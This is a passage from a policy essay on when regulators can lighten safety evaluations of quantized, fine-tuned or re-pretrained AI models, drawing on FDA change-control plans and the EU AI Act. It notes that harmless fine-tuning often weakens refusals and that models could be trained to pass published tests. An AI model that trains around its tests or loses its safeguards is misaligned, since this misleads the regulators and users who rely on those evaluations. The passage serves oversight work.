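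CERRE argues that routine updates should normally stay exempt, because developers might otherwise delay improvements. The AI Office could periodically check whether many small updates add up to a substantial one, though CERRE acknowledges that this would add to the burden.

It also cites the EU's general guidance on product rules, under which a manufacturer that substantially modifies a product need not repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect. This is sensible for a machine with a new motor, since an engineer can tell which parts the motor affects, but nobody can yet do the same for a fine-tuned language model. CERRE adds that the rules on modification fit general-purpose systems poorly, because these systems have no initial assessment to serve as a baseline.

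The simplest proposal is to rerun the automated tests on every version. Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend this even after harmless fine-tuning, in every language the model will be used in, including languages absent from the training data. They also advise running the same automatic classifier on answers to harmless prompts, in case the fine-tuned model's style has changed how the classifier labels them. Small developers could do at least some of this work, since the 45 fine-tuning runs in the main experiment took about 44 hours on an Apple laptop.

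*SafeTune* (2026) provides software for measuring and repairing lost safeguards, and argues that whoever did the fine-tuning is best placed to use it. Fraser and colleagues would go further, repeating the training as well as the tests under various settings, but they acknowledge the expense and environmental impact of the extra computing.

This proposal is hard to improve on for automated tests, because running them on the candidate gives direct evidence of its behavior, while a similarity score gives only indirect evidence. The remaining use for similarity is to help decide which of the slow expert tests to repeat.

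### Approving changes in advance

A regulator could also approve changes before the developer makes them, as FDA does under the plans it suggested in its reply to Harrison.ai. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. Once FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each.

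For example, a company might plan to retrain its lung-scan software every six months. The plan could require each new version to find at least as many tumours as the original without raising more false alarms.

This reduces the manufacturer's paperwork but not its testing. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), a law firm's analysis of the previous version of the guidance, explains that the manufacturer must verify and validate the entire device for each modification. The test data must be new to the software and should generally come from different sites than the training data. If a test fails, the manufacturer cannot make the change unless it resolves the failure, for instance by tracing it to a cause unrelated to the plan. An AI regulator would have to watch that exception closely, since a developer could use it to explain away a bad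 result.

*Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023), a joint statement by the US FDA, Health Canada and the UK's MHRA, limits planned changes to those within the device's intended use. It also calls for ways to detect and reverse a failed change, and for attention to the cumulative effect of many changes.

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act similarly exempts high-risk systems that keep learning after release from a new assessment for changes that their provider specified and assessed at the outset. CERRE notes that the EU has agreed to postpone compliance with the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028, so there is little experience with this provision. The provision also doesn't cover general-purpose models as such.

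The developer of a general-purpose model could try to set limits in the same way, by calculating before release how far fine-tuning could change the model's behaviour, but Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that this will be possible soon. Deep networks learn in such a complicated way that nobody can generally predict how new data will change them before seeing the data.

Predicting a model's behaviour is difficult even when the training data are available. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for predicting unintended behaviour before training begins. In one test, it predicted that a Qwen model would show the behaviour 23.2 per cent of the time, but the trained model showed it 63.4 per cent of the time. A regulator relying on that prediction, with a limit of 30 per cent, would have approved the change. The method is still useful as a warning, because it predicted the right direction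 when searching the data by keyword or meaning predicted no risk. It also used only about a tenth to a quarter as much computing time as fine-tuning.

A plan like the FDA's avoids the problem because nobody has to predict what the training will do. The regulator and the developer agree in advance on what the tests must show, and the developer withholds any version that fails.

### Seven conditions

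The failures described in earlier sections suggest what a regulator should insist on before allowing a lighter review.

1. Evaluators compare every candidate with one fixed reference that has passed a full evaluation. This prevents the kind of drift seen in surgical meshes and metal hips.
2. The regulator judges each hazard separately, as the EU code already requires. An average can hide a large change, as it did for Han and Takahashi's tool-using model.
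3. The regulator sets the margins before anyone runs the tests, a step missing from the equivalence claims that Singh examined. Choi and colleagues would also record who chose the limit and who accepted the risk, which would make it harder to blame a statistical convention later.
4. Nobody waives the tests of safeguards and propensities, since tests of this kind stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.
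5. Someone independent of the developer can run both models, so the developer has to keep the reference model's weights. The EU code does nearly the opposite by waiving outside evaluation.
6. If the reference fails, the candidates cleared against it lose their status, because trouble with one medical device often meant trouble with its descendants. Developers should not need the six months that the EU code allows, since they could run the test that exposed the fault on every related model within days.
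7. The developer or user keeps monitoring the model after release and can return to an earlier version. Doctors discovered the problem with Eprex only through reports from patients' treatment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends regular snapshots of a system, continuous comparison with its assessed baseline, and limits that trigger a reassessment.

Under these conditions, similarity would shorten a review but would never replace it completely.

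### Three cases

The table applies the conditions to a 4-bit copy of an evaluated model, a hospital's fine-tuned version of an open-weight model, and a new model pretrained with an old recipe.

| Test | 4-bit copy | Hospital's model | New pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short automated tests of dangerous abilities | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Slow expert tests of weapons and hacking ability | Drop if the short tests show no gain | Drop if the data avoids these subjects and the short tests show no gain | Keep, unless the model is clearly weaker than the reference |
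| Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks | Keep | Keep, in every language served | Keep |
| Behaviour on long tasks with tools | Keep | Keep if the model has tools | Keep |
| Tests for the particular use | Keep if the use is sensitive | Keep | Keep if the use is sensitive |

#### The 4-bit copy

A developer that has only rounded the weights of an already evaluated model has the best case for a lighter review, because rounding teaches the model nothing new. If short tests confirm that the copy is no better than the original at anything dangerous, repeating weeks of expert testing on weapons would probably reveal very little.

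A lighter review would still have to include refusal tests, because compression can change a model's answers even when its accuracy stays about the same. These tests need not be large, since the paired comparison described earlier might take only about 1,100 prompts.

The copy may also reach different users. It needs roughly a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit original, so if the developer publishes the weights, more people can run it at home without the developer's filters. The original evaluation is relevant to that use only if the evaluators also tested the model without the filters.

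A developer that compresses every model the same way could ask the regulator to approve the method in advance, along with the tests each copy must pass.

#### The hospital's model

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an evaluated open-weight model on its own records to advise patients on whether they need urgent care. The hospital can reasonably skip the expert tests on hacking and weapons, unless its records include research on dangerous pathogens. It has the weights of both models, so it can also compare them directly.

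The more likely danger is bad medical advice, which the original evaluation may never have covered. A sample report in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes fine-tuning that reduced a model's rate of urgent-care recommendations from 29.0 to 10.8 per cent. The drop could mean fewer needless visits or more missed emergencies, and the hospital can find out which only by testing the model on cases where doctors know the right answer.

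A good result elsewhere with the same training procedure is not enough to justify a lighter review. Choi and colleagues point out that training on a hospital's own records makes it a new procedure, so the published results do not apply. The hospital should test the model it intends to use. If it retrains the model regularly and also wants evidence about the procedure, it would need 22 training runs without a failure to show, with 90 per cent confidence, that no more than one run in ten fails. One of Nikkumbh and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took 78 minutes on a laptop. At that rate, 22 runs would take about 29 hours, though a larger model would need much more computing power. A failure rate of one in ten would still be far too high for advice about emergencies, so the hospital would have to test every new version anyway.

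A lighter review also has to retest whether the model refuses harmful requests. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that safeguards weakened more when the fine-tuning data resembled the model's safety training data, even if the fine-tuning data was harmless. Records about overdoses and self-harm may well resemble safety training data.

Other software in the hospital may depend on the model too. CERRE gives the example of a system that scores patients' risk before surgery. An update makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients, but a second system that uses the scores to decide when to raise an alarm gets worse, because its developer calibrated it to the old scores. The hospital therefore has to test connected systems together and keep monitoring them. Paulsen, a digital health official at the FDA, makes the same point in slides, quoting the view that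 AI needs monitoring "in the environment in which it is being used".

#### The new pretraining run

A developer that reuses an old training recipe but starts from new random weights should expect a full evaluation, because the two models share no weights. If the developer has also added newer data, the recipe is different too.

One earlier success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. After N runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − δ^(1/N), at a confidence level of 1 − δ. At 90 per cent confidence, that limit is 90 per cent after one run, and it takes 22 runs to bring it below 10 per cent. Choi and colleagues could repeat fine-tuning thousands of times, but no developer would pretrain a leading model 22 times to satisfy a regulator. Even McCoy and colleagues' versions of BERT, which started from the same pretrained weights, differed greatly on harder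 cases.

The developer can still save time by reusing the test designs, the software and the reference model's recorded answers. If the new model scores clearly below the reference model on a hazard, the regulator could also shorten the expert tests for that hazard. The low score would justify this whether or not the two models had the same recipe.

### What a dropped test saves and what it risks

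Dropping a test makes financial sense only if the test costs more than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

cost of test > p × d × L

Here p is the probability that the candidate has gained the hazard, d is the probability that the test would reveal it, and L is the loss if the hazard goes undetected. Suppose an expert test costs $200,000, would reveal the hazard 80 per cent of the time, and could prevent a loss of $1 billion. Dropping the test saves money on average only if p is below 1 in 4,000. To show that with 95 per cent confidence from past cases alone, researchers would need about 12,000 similar pairs of models with no dangerous changes.

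No foreseeable record will be that large, so a regulator also needs a reason to think the hazard is unlikely. Regulators have such a reason for weapons knowledge in a 4-bit copy, but they have no comparable reason to expect a fine-tuned model to keep its refusals.

Suppose the hospital's tests of refusals and medical advice cost $5,000 and could prevent $1 million of harm, with the same chance of success. Skipping them is worthwhile only if fewer than 1 in 160 such models have a serious problem. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, harmless fine-tuning clearly weakened refusals in 84 of 138 models. Real hospital models may have problems much less often, but the rate would have to be about a hundred times lower to justify skipping the tests.

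Too much testing also does harm. A $200,000 test is a small expense for a leading AI company but could exceed the hospital's budget for the project. If the hospital gives up and keeps worse software, its patients lose out. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds it unclear whether the AI Act regulates certain modified models, so small firms may also have to pay for legal advice before they test anything.

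Hacker and Holweg suggest that the original developer test the base model on standard benchmarks, and that the company modifying it test the new version in the setting where people will use it. They also argue that one developer can often fix a problem at the source more cheaply than a thousand customers can deal with it separately.

The original developer could make its customers' share of the work easier by publishing its automated safety tests and the reference model's answers along with the weights. The hospital would then only have to run those tests and add its own medical cases. Since anyone could train a model to pass published tests, the regulator would also need some private ones, which it could run for small developers at little or no charge.
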